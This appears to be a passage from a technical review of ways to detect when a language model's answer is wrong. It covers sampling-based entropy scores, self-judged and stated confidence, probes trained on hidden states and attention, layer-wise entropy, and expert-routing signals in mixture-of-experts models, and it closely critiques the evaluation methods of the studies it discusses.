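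When answers are numbers or option letters, grouping them needs no language model. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) computed the entropy of five extracted answers for each of 130 prompts. ROC-AUC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five samples allow only seven different entropy values, so many prompts have the same score. GPT-4o also made few mistakes, and the 95% interval for its ROC-AUC ran from 0.51 to 0.77.

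The ROC-AUC was 0.68 on school mathematics, 0.66 on multiple choice and 0.96 on instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The 0.96 is misleading because the "answer" for those prompts was whether the output met the constraint. The score was therefore built from the same check that marked the output correct, and a system that can run that check doesn't need a confidence score.

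Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, testing 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two agreement scores, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both are computed from the similarity of every pair of sampled answers. Deg measures how similar the answers are on average, and EigV estimates how many distinct meanings they contain. But how well each method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

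### The probabilities of the top K answers

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, generate ten answers but don't compare their meanings. Their score, PRO, keeps the $K$ answers whose sequence probability is at least a cut-off $\alpha$. With $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$ for those probabilities,

$$\text{PRO} = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_K}.$$

This is a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers. The $K$ answers contribute $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$ to that entropy. Every other answer has a probability of at most $p_K$, so together the others contribute at least $-(1 - \sum p_i)\ln p_K$. Adding the two gives the formula.

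If only the top answer passes the cut-off, PRO is that answer's negative log-probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. If a second answer with a probability of 0.2 also passes, PRO rises to 1.15. PRO can therefore reflect a likely second answer, which the top answer's sequence probability does not, but it doesn't distinguish a second answer that contradicts the first from one that rewords it.

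On three question sets and five models (versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon), PRO had an average ROC-AUC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for sequence probability and 0.618 for semantic entropy. About two-thirds of PRO's lead over sequence probability comes from one model, Llama 2 13B, on two of the question sets. On the other 13 combinations of model and question set, the gain was never more than 0.032.

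The comparison also seems to favour PRO in two ways. Nguyen and colleagues marked answers using ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3, which tends to reward scores that fall with length. They also computed semantic entropy from diverse beam search, which is designed to produce varied answers, so the groups need not reflect how often the model would give each answer in random sampling. This may explain part of the gap between 0.618 and the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues found.

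PRO is training-free in that it doesn't train a classifier, but it does use labels. Nguyen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each model and dataset using about 100 labeled examples, and the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. They suggest 0.4 when no labels are available. For a fair comparison, a probe should get the same 100 examples, at least for choosing its settings.

### Errors the model repeats

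If all ten sampled answers name Sydney as Australia's capital, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as when all ten name Canberra. Repeated sampling shows how stable an answer is, and a model that learned a popular misconception will give it every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested each score separately on the self-consistent errors and on the other errors, mixing each group with an equal number of correct answers. The table shows the range of ROC-AUC across four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

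| Score | Errors that vary | Errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The result for semantic entropy largely follows from the definition. If every wrong answer has an entropy of 0, no correct answer can have a lower one, so at best every pair is a tie and the ROC-AUC is 0.5. The same selection raises its ROC-AUC in the other column, where every error comes with some disagreement. The drops for the other two scores are more informative because they don't follow from the definition.

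Tan and colleagues found that as models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer. The number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. The share of errors that resampling can't catch therefore grows with model size. A second model may help, since Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

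### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True), the self-judgement score that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, normally needs a token probability. For interfaces that return only text, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also uses a variant that samples the verdict several times and takes the share of "True" as the score. With ten verdicts, the score can take only eleven values.

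Unlike semantic entropy, P(True) can differ between two answers to the same question, and it doesn't directly penalise long answers. It can also catch some repeated errors, since judging an answer is a different task from producing one. But the same weights produce the answer and judge it, so a misconception can affect both. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, which makes those samples harder to judge than other text. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved calibration more than ROC-AUC.

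Published P(True) scores can come from versions that need very different amounts of sampling and labelling. Farquhar and colleagues used a strong version whose prompt included the sampled answers and up to 20 marked examples, so it needed as many samples as semantic entropy, plus some labels. P(True) seemed to improve with model size in their tests, so it may not lag on current models as it did on Llama 2 and similar ones.

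### Confidence as a number or a phrase

The easiest method for a closed model is to ask how confident it is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer a question and then give an integer from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), without reasoning first.

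Models use very little of the numerical scale when stating their confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95 and was right on 85% of the questions where it did so.

Dai and Wang nevertheless report fairly high ROC-AUC values, from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. The 0.79 for Gemini is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so answers with a reply of 100 were hardly more likely than average to be correct. With those percentages, even a perfect ranking of all the remaining answers would give a ROC-AUC of only about 0.57 if ties count half, or 0.80 if they count as wins. This calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over three datasets, but the gap between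 0.57 and 0.79 is large enough to treat the 0.79 with caution.

Stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 worked somewhat better than on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang's measure of how efficiently confidence separates right from wrong answers rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The measure splits replies at 0.9 or 0.95 of the full scale, so the gain doesn't show that confidence ranked the answers better overall.

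Small models do worse at stating their confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven models with a minimal prompt and greedy decoding, and six of them gave a confidence of at least 95% on more than 87% of trials. Replacing the numbers with ten categories didn't fix this and disrupted the models' answers. Many probe studies use open models of about this size, where stated confidence is nearly constant and therefore an easy baseline to beat. Sequence probability, P(True) and agreement among samples are harder baselines.

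## Probes trained on hidden states and attention

A probe needs open weights and labelled answers, so it is worth using only if it beats these harder baselines. Many published probes do, sometimes by a wide margin, but part of that margin can come from how researchers choose the layer, the token and the test questions.

### Building a probe

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and keep its answers.
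2. Mark each answer correct or incorrect.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, and record the hidden state there for every answer.
4. Divide the questions into a training part, a validation part and a test part.
5. Fit the probe on the training part.
6. Repeat this for other layers and positions, and keep the combination that does best on the validation part.
7. Score the test answers with that probe and compute the ROC-AUC.

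In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) followed roughly this procedure with four Mistral and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used ten datasets, usually with 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing.

Most probes are logistic regressions. For a hidden state $h$, the probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is correct:

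$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The last term penalises large weights. Only $w \cdot h$ affects the order of the answers, so the offset and the S-shaped curve make no difference to the ROC-AUC.

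Difference of means is an even simpler probe. It takes the average hidden state of the correct training answers, subtracts the average of the incorrect ones, and uses the result as the weights:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{h}_{\text{incorrect}}, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot h$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Three correct answers have the states (2, 9), (3, 1) and (4, 5), and three incorrect ones have (−1, 6), (0, 0) and (1, −3). The averages are (3, 5) and (0, 1), so difference of means gives $w$ = (3, 4). The dot products with $w$ are 42, 13 and 32 for the correct answers and 21, 0 and −9 for the incorrect ones. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.889. Difference of means gives the second number more weight because its averages are further apart, but the first number alone would separate the two groups perfectly. Logistic regression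 can fit weights that rely mostly on the first number.

Logistic regression has the opposite weakness because it can fit almost any set of labels. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, some set of weights will perfectly separate nearly any 4,097 training answers, even if the labels are random. A probe's ROC-AUC on its own training data therefore doesn't show whether it has learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The penalty on large weights, which limits this overfitting, matters most when there are few labels.

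The training labels also affect the result. Srey and colleagues trained probes on the same Qwen3-8B answers using labels from ROUGE, AlignScore or a judging model. Probes trained on the judging model's labels performed best, partly because the same model also labeled the test answers. In a sample of 100 SciQ answers, a human marker agreed with ROUGE-L's labels on 55% and with the judging model's on 94%.

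### Leaks

If a study samples several answers to each question, all the answers to a question have to go into the same part of the train-test split. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. A random 80/20 split of the 1,000 answers would put about eight answers to each question in the training set and two in the test set. A probe could then reach a test ROC-AUC of 1 by learning which questions the model gets right, even if it were useless on new questions. One way to check for this is to give each question a random label, shared by all its answers, and retrain the probe. If no question appears in both sets, the test ROC-AUC should be about 0.5.

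Choosing the layer on the test data causes a smaller leak. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect test answers, the ROC-AUC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the best of 32 independent useless scores would average about 0.58. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but researchers often search over token positions too, which increases it.

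Published descriptions don't always rule out such leaks. Alkiek and colleagues chose their layers from a sweep on MedQA but don't state which part of the data they used. This can't have inflated their results on two other datasets, because they had already fixed the layers. Srey and colleagues stop training when the validation ROC-AUC stops improving, but describe only a training part (80%) and a test part (20%). If they also used the test part for validation, their figures are slightly too high, probably for every type of feature.

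Even rescaling features can leak a little information from the held-out data into training. Researchers often subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and they should compute both from the training data alone, as Srey and colleagues did.

### Which token to use

A language model generates text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of the question can't depend on the answer that follows. If the model answers one question 30 times, all 30 answers share that hidden state. A probe trained on it gives them all the same score, so its within-question ROC-AUC is exactly 0.5. The probe can only predict whether the model is likely to answer the question correctly.

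The last token of the response comes after the answer, but it may be a full stop at the end of a long explanation. Orgad and colleagues therefore looked for the "exact answer" tokens, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". These are the tokens that would make the response right or wrong if they changed. The table gives ROC-AUC values for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and then for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. (WinoBias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right profession when a gender stereotype may point to the wrong one.)

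| Score | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the response | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.75 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

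The probe performed best at the exact answer tokens in all six cases, but the size of the gain varied widely. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUC was only 0.02 higher than at the last token. Using the exact answer tokens also improved the logit baseline in four of the six cases, so a fair comparison has to give both methods the same tokens. The probe's lead for Llama on TriviaQA is then only 0.04.

The probe's lead is largest on WinoBias, perhaps because it can predict many errors there just by detecting that a gender stereotype points to the wrong person. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, but a model that follows the stereotype will choose the designer. This explanation would fit the ROC-AUC of 0.80 to 0.82 at the end of the question, before the model has generated an answer.

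When Orgad and colleagues tested probes at every layer and token, the ROC-AUC was high right after the question, fell as the response began, peaked at the exact answer and rose again towards the end. Probes on middle and later layers usually scored highest.

The way Orgad and colleagues found the exact answer may have introduced its own leak. On open-ended questions, a program first searched the response for the reference answer, and a language model picked out the answer only if that search failed. The two procedures may choose slightly different tokens, and the first mostly applies to correct answers, so the probe could learn which procedure chose the token. This is less of a concern on WinoBias, where there are only two candidate professions, and the gain there was still 0.07. They guarded against a related problem by dropping responses in which they couldn't find an exact answer, because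 most of those would have been wrong.

They also tested whether the hidden state of the greedy answer could predict how the model would behave over 30 sampled answers to the same TriviaQA question. Across the four models, the probes identified questions with more than ten different answers at a ROC-AUC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the ROC-AUC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Checking whether samples agree also misses these repeated errors, so a probe may not help much in catching them.

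### Probes on a different task

Most probes that Orgad and colleagues trained on one dataset had a ROC-AUC above 0.5 on the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they replaced any value $A$ below 0.5 with $1 - A$, so no result could fall below chance. They also used each test dataset's own labels to pick the layer and token for that dataset, which biases the ROC-AUC upwards.

Even so, the transferred probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of commonsense problems. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truth rather than a universal one. A general signal may still exist, however, if a probe trained on a single dataset relies instead on features that work only there. Poor transfer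 is consistent with both explanations.

### Before and after the answer

Alkiek and colleagues compared a probe at the end of the prompt with one at the end of the answer, using Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Their headline figures are 0.63 before and 0.83 after on MedQA, and 0.81 before and 0.92 after on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. But they had first fine-tuned the model to make its hidden states at those two positions predict correctness, so the figures don't measure how much information was there originally. They also report results for the unmodified model, both when it answers directly and when it first reasons at length. (MedMCQA is another set of medical exam questions.)

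| Task and mode | Before, unmodified | Before, fine-tuned | After, unmodified | After, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.594 | 0.639 | 0.716 | 0.840 |
| MedQA, reasoning | 0.572 | 0.610 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.611 | 0.655 | 0.680 | 0.759 |
| MedMCQA, reasoning | 0.645 | 0.659 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| BBH, direct | 0.735 | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.914 |
| BBH, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.928 |

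The later probe does better in every row, but in the unmodified model the difference on BBH is only about 0.02, which is roughly one standard error of a single AUC given about 147 wrong direct answers. The difference is much clearer on MedQA, especially with reasoning, though part of it could come from responses that reached the 10,000-token limit without an answer. These responses count as wrong and are probably easy to recognise.

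Fine-tuning helped most after direct answers, adding 0.12 on MedQA and 0.16 on BBH. Token position may explain some of this. The prompt required a structured response with the answer letter near the end, so the last token is probably closing punctuation. If the most useful information is at the answer letter, as Orgad and colleagues' results suggest, fine-tuning may have taught the model to carry it forward to the last token. Probing the unmodified model at the answer letter would test this.

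With fine-tuning, the later probe also did better on two other models, Gemma 4 E4B and Cogito v1 8B, and on four sizes of Qwen. The earlier probe is still useful because it only requires processing the prompt, which took 0.08 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for an average direct answer to a MedQA question. A system can therefore use it to skip an attempt that is likely to fail.

### How much elaborate features add

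Researchers have proposed many alternatives to plain hidden states, often testing each with its own prompts, labels and type of probe. Srey and colleagues held these constant when they compared 19 feature types. They used about 1,000 answers per dataset, a fifth of them for testing, and repeated the main experiment with five random seeds. The table gives averages for some of the features when training and test questions come from the same dataset. The size column is for Llama 3.1 8B.

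| Feature | Numbers per answer | ROC-AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state averaged over tokens and layers | 4,096 | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Lookback Ratio (attention to the prompt or to the answer) | 1,024 | 0.824 | 0.208 |
| Hidden state of the last token at the last layer | 4,096 | 0.819 | 0.216 |
| Attention to the two previous answer tokens | 2,048 | 0.812 | 0.216 |
| Hidden states of all layers, averaged over tokens | 135,168 | 0.809 | 0.268 |
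| Ten highest token probabilities at every layer | 320 | 0.765 | 0.200 |
| Internal Variance (disagreement between layers, plus entropy) | 3 | 0.756 | 0.154 |
| Ten highest token probabilities at the last layer | 10 | 0.753 | 0.185 |
| Average token entropy | 1 | 0.583 | 0.326 |
| Average log-probability of the top token | 1 | 0.528 | 0.311 |

The differences among the top three are too small to rank them. Keeping the layers separate did slightly worse than averaging them, which isn't surprising given that it had more than 135,000 weights to fit from about 800 answers. Internal Variance reached a ROC-AUC of 0.756 using only three numbers and had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the 19. Its ECE of 0.154 is still high, so none of these probabilities should be trusted without recalibration.

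The gap of about 0.25 between hidden states and token entropy probably overstates what probes add. On the multiple-choice and yes/no datasets, the model had to write "Answer:" before its choice, so averaging entropy over tokens mixes the one informative token with formatting that the model is nearly certain about. The entropy of the answer token alone would be a better baseline.

When Srey and colleagues replaced logistic regression with two kinds of small neural network on Qwen3-8B, the probes improved on the weaker features, especially those with only a few numbers, but improved little on hidden states and attention. A linear probe also reached most of its final ROC-AUC with 128 to 256 labelled answers. One person could mark that many short answers in a day, which makes probes more practical, although choosing the layer and running the final test also require labels.

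How well probes separate correct from incorrect answers can depend on the prompt. On two multiple-choice datasets, Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to give only the answer, to write one sentence of reasoning first, or to reason step by step. Probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, even though the model's accuracy didn't fall. Step-by-step reasoning recovered some of that loss, and probes occasionally did better with it than with the answer alone. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' performance.

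Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases with little information about correctness, while step-by-step reasoning contains more relevant content. Longer reasoning may also dilute features averaged over the whole response, which could explain why it often still does worse than a direct answer. To test this, they averaged over only the answer tokens in Gemma's responses to yes/no questions. Some hidden-state features improved, but several probability features became much worse, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. These experiments used one random seed, so small differences could be noise.

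### Features from attention

The Lookback Ratio compares how much attention a head gives to the prompt with how much it gives to the answer so far. For each new token, take the average weight per prompt token, $A_{\text{prompt}}$, and the average weight per earlier answer token, $A_{\text{answer}}$. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{answer}}}$$

If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on 20 prompt tokens, 0.3 on five earlier answer tokens and 0.1 on the current token, the average is 0.03 per prompt token and 0.06 per earlier answer token, so $R$ is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.06) = 1/3. Averaging $R$ over the answer gives one number per head, and the probe learns which heads matter. The ratio comes from Lookback Lens, which detects answers that depart from a supplied document, but in the comparison by Srey and colleagues it also did well on questions without a document.

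The average ratio also carries some information about answer length. The first answer token has no earlier answer tokens to attend to, so its ratio is always 1, which pulls the average towards 1 more strongly in short answers. If the correctness labels depend on length, the probe can use this information to predict them.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, measure how widely a head spreads its attention, regardless of where it goes. With weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that sum to 1, their Head Entropy is

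$$H = -\ln \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j^2.$$

The order-2 Rényi entropy of a head's attention is the negative natural log of the sum of its squared attention weights. It is 0 if the head puts all its attention on one token and $\ln 10$, or 2.30, if it divides its attention evenly among ten. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.65. Ostmeier and colleagues average this entropy over the tokens of the question or the answer and fit a logistic regression to the averages, with a penalty that sets many heads' coefficients to exactly zero.

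Ostmeier and colleagues argue that training tends to disrupt spread-out attention patterns, so a pattern that is still spread out may mark something the model didn't learn well. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, head entropy did fall during training. The mathematical step is less convincing. They claim that the Schatten-2 norm of the softmax's derivatives, which measures how strongly attention responds to small changes in its inputs, rises with entropy. But the norm is 0.5 when attention is split evenly between two tokens and only 0.3 when it is split evenly among ten, where entropy is higher. They describe the argument as motivation, not a guarantee, and their experimental results don't depend on it.

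The evaluation used five Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and MedMCQA. The method matched or beat the baselines when trained and tested on the same dataset. On datasets it wasn't trained on, its ROC-AUC was on average 8.5% higher than the Lookback Ratio's. When it used only the question, before the model had answered, its ROC-AUC was 17.7% higher than the closest baseline's.

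Answer length may confound these results too. An attention head's maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens it can attend to, so it rises as the answer gets longer. Ostmeier and colleagues marked answers by exact match and F1, both of which penalise extra words. On HotpotQA, the two Llama models wrote 48 tokens on average and matched the reference 17% and 38% of the time, while Qwen3-8B wrote eight tokens and matched 57%. A baseline that used only answer length would help to show how much of the result length explains. Answer length can't affect the question-only result in this way.

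### Following uncertainty through the layers

A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, giving a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It roughly indicates which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, use only the entropy of these distributions. For a vector $z$, the distribution is

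$$q = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{Norm}(z)\big)$$

where Norm is the model's final rescaling step and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into logits.

The method computes entropy at three points in each layer: the attention output, the feedforward output, and the hidden state after both are added. A model with 32 layers yields 96 numbers per answer. The idea is that entropy should fall steadily through the layers when the model produces a well-supported answer, and stay higher or fall less evenly when it doesn't.

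With a small neural network as the probe, TriLens had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 to 0.94 across four datasets and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was the best of seven methods in 11 of the 12 dataset-model combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier reached 0.83. With logistic regression instead, TriLens averaged 0.878, compared with 0.814 for the entropy of the hidden state alone, so including the attention and feedforward outputs improved the result.

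The logistic regression average is probably more reliable, because the neural network's average drops from about 0.91 in the main results to 0.869 in later control runs described as using the same protocol.

The task also differs from judging a model's own answers. Yang and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect examples, and on two of the datasets, HaluEval and SQuAD2, the model seems to have processed supplied examples instead of writing answers itself. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, so they may also differ from the true ones in style. When the hidden-state entropy of a single layer was used, the best layer for Gemma-2-9B was the second of 42 on HaluEval but near the last on TriviaQA. A layer this early seems more likely to reflect wording than a judgement about facts.

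When Yang and colleagues trained TriLens on one dataset and tested it on another, it still averaged 0.848, compared with 0.678 for the hidden-state classifier. This is much better transfer than Orgad and colleagues found, but Yang's datasets all test question answering and share the same balanced design.

### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that a researcher with labelled examples can extract information about correctness from the model's internals. The model may not use that information when it writes its answer. A hidden state can contain a lot of information that has little effect on the next word, and the probe's weights come from training on the researcher's labels, not from the model.

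Orgad and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model makes full use of the information about correctness in its internals. They sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. Because all 30 answers are to the same question, the probe can't succeed just by detecting easy questions. This method improved the instruction-tuned Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA, WinoBias and mathematics. The gain was small where the model was already usually right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where it was mostly wrong or gave many different answers.

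Those large gains partly result from how the researchers formed the groups. If one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, a majority vote will almost always choose it, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will look better. If the correct answer appears in five of the 30 samples, even a random choice is right 17% of the time. Random choice is therefore a more informative baseline than majority vote. The possible leak in locating the exact answer would also matter if the researchers used the same procedure on the sampled answers.

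Orgad and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that a model can encode the correct answer and still generate a wrong one. If the model fully used this information when generating answers, a probe would have little to add. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers and may have learned general patterns, such as which kinds of answer tend to be right, that the model never applies when answering.

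Srey and colleagues ran factual claims written by one model through a second model and trained probes on the second model's internals. These probes were competitive with probes trained on the internals of the model that wrote the claims, and occasionally better. In such cases the probe may be detecting something about the text that any capable model represents, rather than a trace of how the first model produced it.

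To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens. One way is to push the hidden state along the probe's direction, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$. Another is to remove that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If pushing a hidden state along the probe's direction, or removing that direction, changes the model's answer or makes it more hesitant, the direction affects the model's behaviour. A large push can create a hidden state that never occurs in normal use, so the evidence is stronger when the push is small and a push of the same size in a random direction has no such effect. If removing the direction changes nothing, the model may still have the same information elsewhere in its hidden states.

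## Expert routing signals in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can record which experts the router selects, as well as hidden states and attention. This design is now common in large open models. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model then in the top fifty of LMArena, a public leaderboard, used it.

### How a router picks experts

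A router holds one learned vector for each of its $N$ experts. It takes the token's hidden state $h$ after the attention step and computes its dot product with each vector, which gives one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $g_1, \dots, g_N$. The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, the set $S$, and adds up their outputs:

$$g = \text{softmax}(Wh), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

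Here $W$ contains the experts' vectors and $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$. Some models rescale the $k$ chosen weights to sum to 1.

The router's choice of experts can be unstable. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) added a little random noise to the router's input in the most sensitive layers of IBM's Granite 3.1 3B model. Of all the experts chosen with or without the noise, on average only 65% were chosen in both cases. A change in which experts process a token may therefore be unrelated to the answer.

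### Routing measures and an example

Fonseca and colleagues built a detector, InnerExpert, that uses several measures of routing. Router entropy measures how widely the router spreads its probability over all the experts for one token:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \ln g_i$$

Expert similarity compares the output vectors $e_i$ of the chosen experts by cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

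$$\text{similarity} = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} g_i\, g_j \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Expert usage covers the whole answer so far. For each expert, add up the weights it received on the tokens it processed, then divide by the total over all experts to get its share $u_i$. The effective number of experts is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i u_i^2}.$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. The router gives experts A to D probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first token of an answer, and 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for the second. Router entropy is 1.19 for both tokens, close to the maximum of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. It would be 0.59 if the router gave one expert 0.85 and the others 0.05 each.

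After the first token, A and B each have half of the usage, so the effective number of experts is 2. After the second, the shares are 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C, and the effective number is 1/0.375, or 2.67. The entropy of these shares rises from 0.69 to 1.04. Both measures rise even though the router spreads its probability no more widely on the second token than on the first. A longer answer gives the layer more chances to use different experts, so usage measures partly reflect length.

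The problem with expert similarity is that it can be higher when the experts agree less. If A and B produce identical outputs for the first token, the formula gives 0.64. If another token has weights of 0.85 and 0.05 and its two experts' outputs are perpendicular, the formula gives 0.725. This happens because the chosen weights don't sum to 1 and because a dominant expert's similarity to itself adds a lot to the score. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would change the scores to 1 and 0.895, which corrects the order in this example.

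Fonseca and colleagues also use Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_i u_i^2$. At any one layer and token, it ranks answers in the same order as the effective number of experts, so the two measures must have the same ROC-AUC there. But their published ROC-AUCs differ by up to 0.11. The difference presumably comes from how the researchers combined values across layers and tokens, and it gives a rough idea of how much such choices affect ROC-AUC.

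### Why routing might track errors

When a router doesn't clearly favour any expert, the model may lack relevant knowledge. This idea comes from ensembles, groups of separately trained models that answer the same question. These models tend to disagree when they lack relevant training data, and disagreement among experts could similarly indicate missing knowledge. Output entropy is a less direct sign because it is also high when many continuations would be fine, as after "The weather is". Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble theory doesn't strictly apply to a single language model, and they treat routing signals as empirical proxies.

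The main evidence for expert routing signals comes from computer vision. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) combined two networks that label every pixel of a traffic scene, one trained on city streets and the other on highways. On unfamiliar road scenes, the combination gave better calibrated uncertainty estimates than an ordinary ensemble on most measures. But the entropy of the gate, which corresponds to router entropy, was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. The study therefore gives more support for using the experts' predictions than for using router entropy.

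Even the evidence for expert disagreement as a signal may not apply to language models. The two vision networks each made a complete prediction, so their predictions could contradict each other. In a language model, each expert contributes one vector to a sum, and two experts' vectors can differ because the experts perform different parts of the computation.

Spread-out routing can also be read more favourably, as a sign that the token benefits from a mixture of experts. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) built CARE on this idea in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*. They added 16 small trainable experts to ordinary dense models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. CARE selects experts from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then adds a few more if their outputs differ too much. With a threshold of 0.8, the token with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1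 and 0.1 would get two experts, and the one with 0.85 for a single expert would get only that expert.

CARE had an accuracy of 53.7% with an average of four experts per token, compared with 52.8% when every token got exactly four and 52.1% when the number varied at random. The gain is small, but it suggests that spread-out routing can be a reason to run more experts, and the answer may be correct if the model runs enough of them.

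Router entropy can also be high because two experts do nearly the same thing. Li and Wicker note that experts' suitability for a token is often correlated, for example when the experts specialise in similar subjects. Splitting probability between two such experts, like splitting it between the answers "Paris" and "It's Paris", raises the entropy even though the model isn't missing any knowledge.

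### InnerExpert on two models

Fonseca and colleagues tested their signals on OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and 16 layers, and on Google's Gemma 4 26B, which has 30 layers. Gemma uses 8 of 128 experts per token, plus one that is always active.

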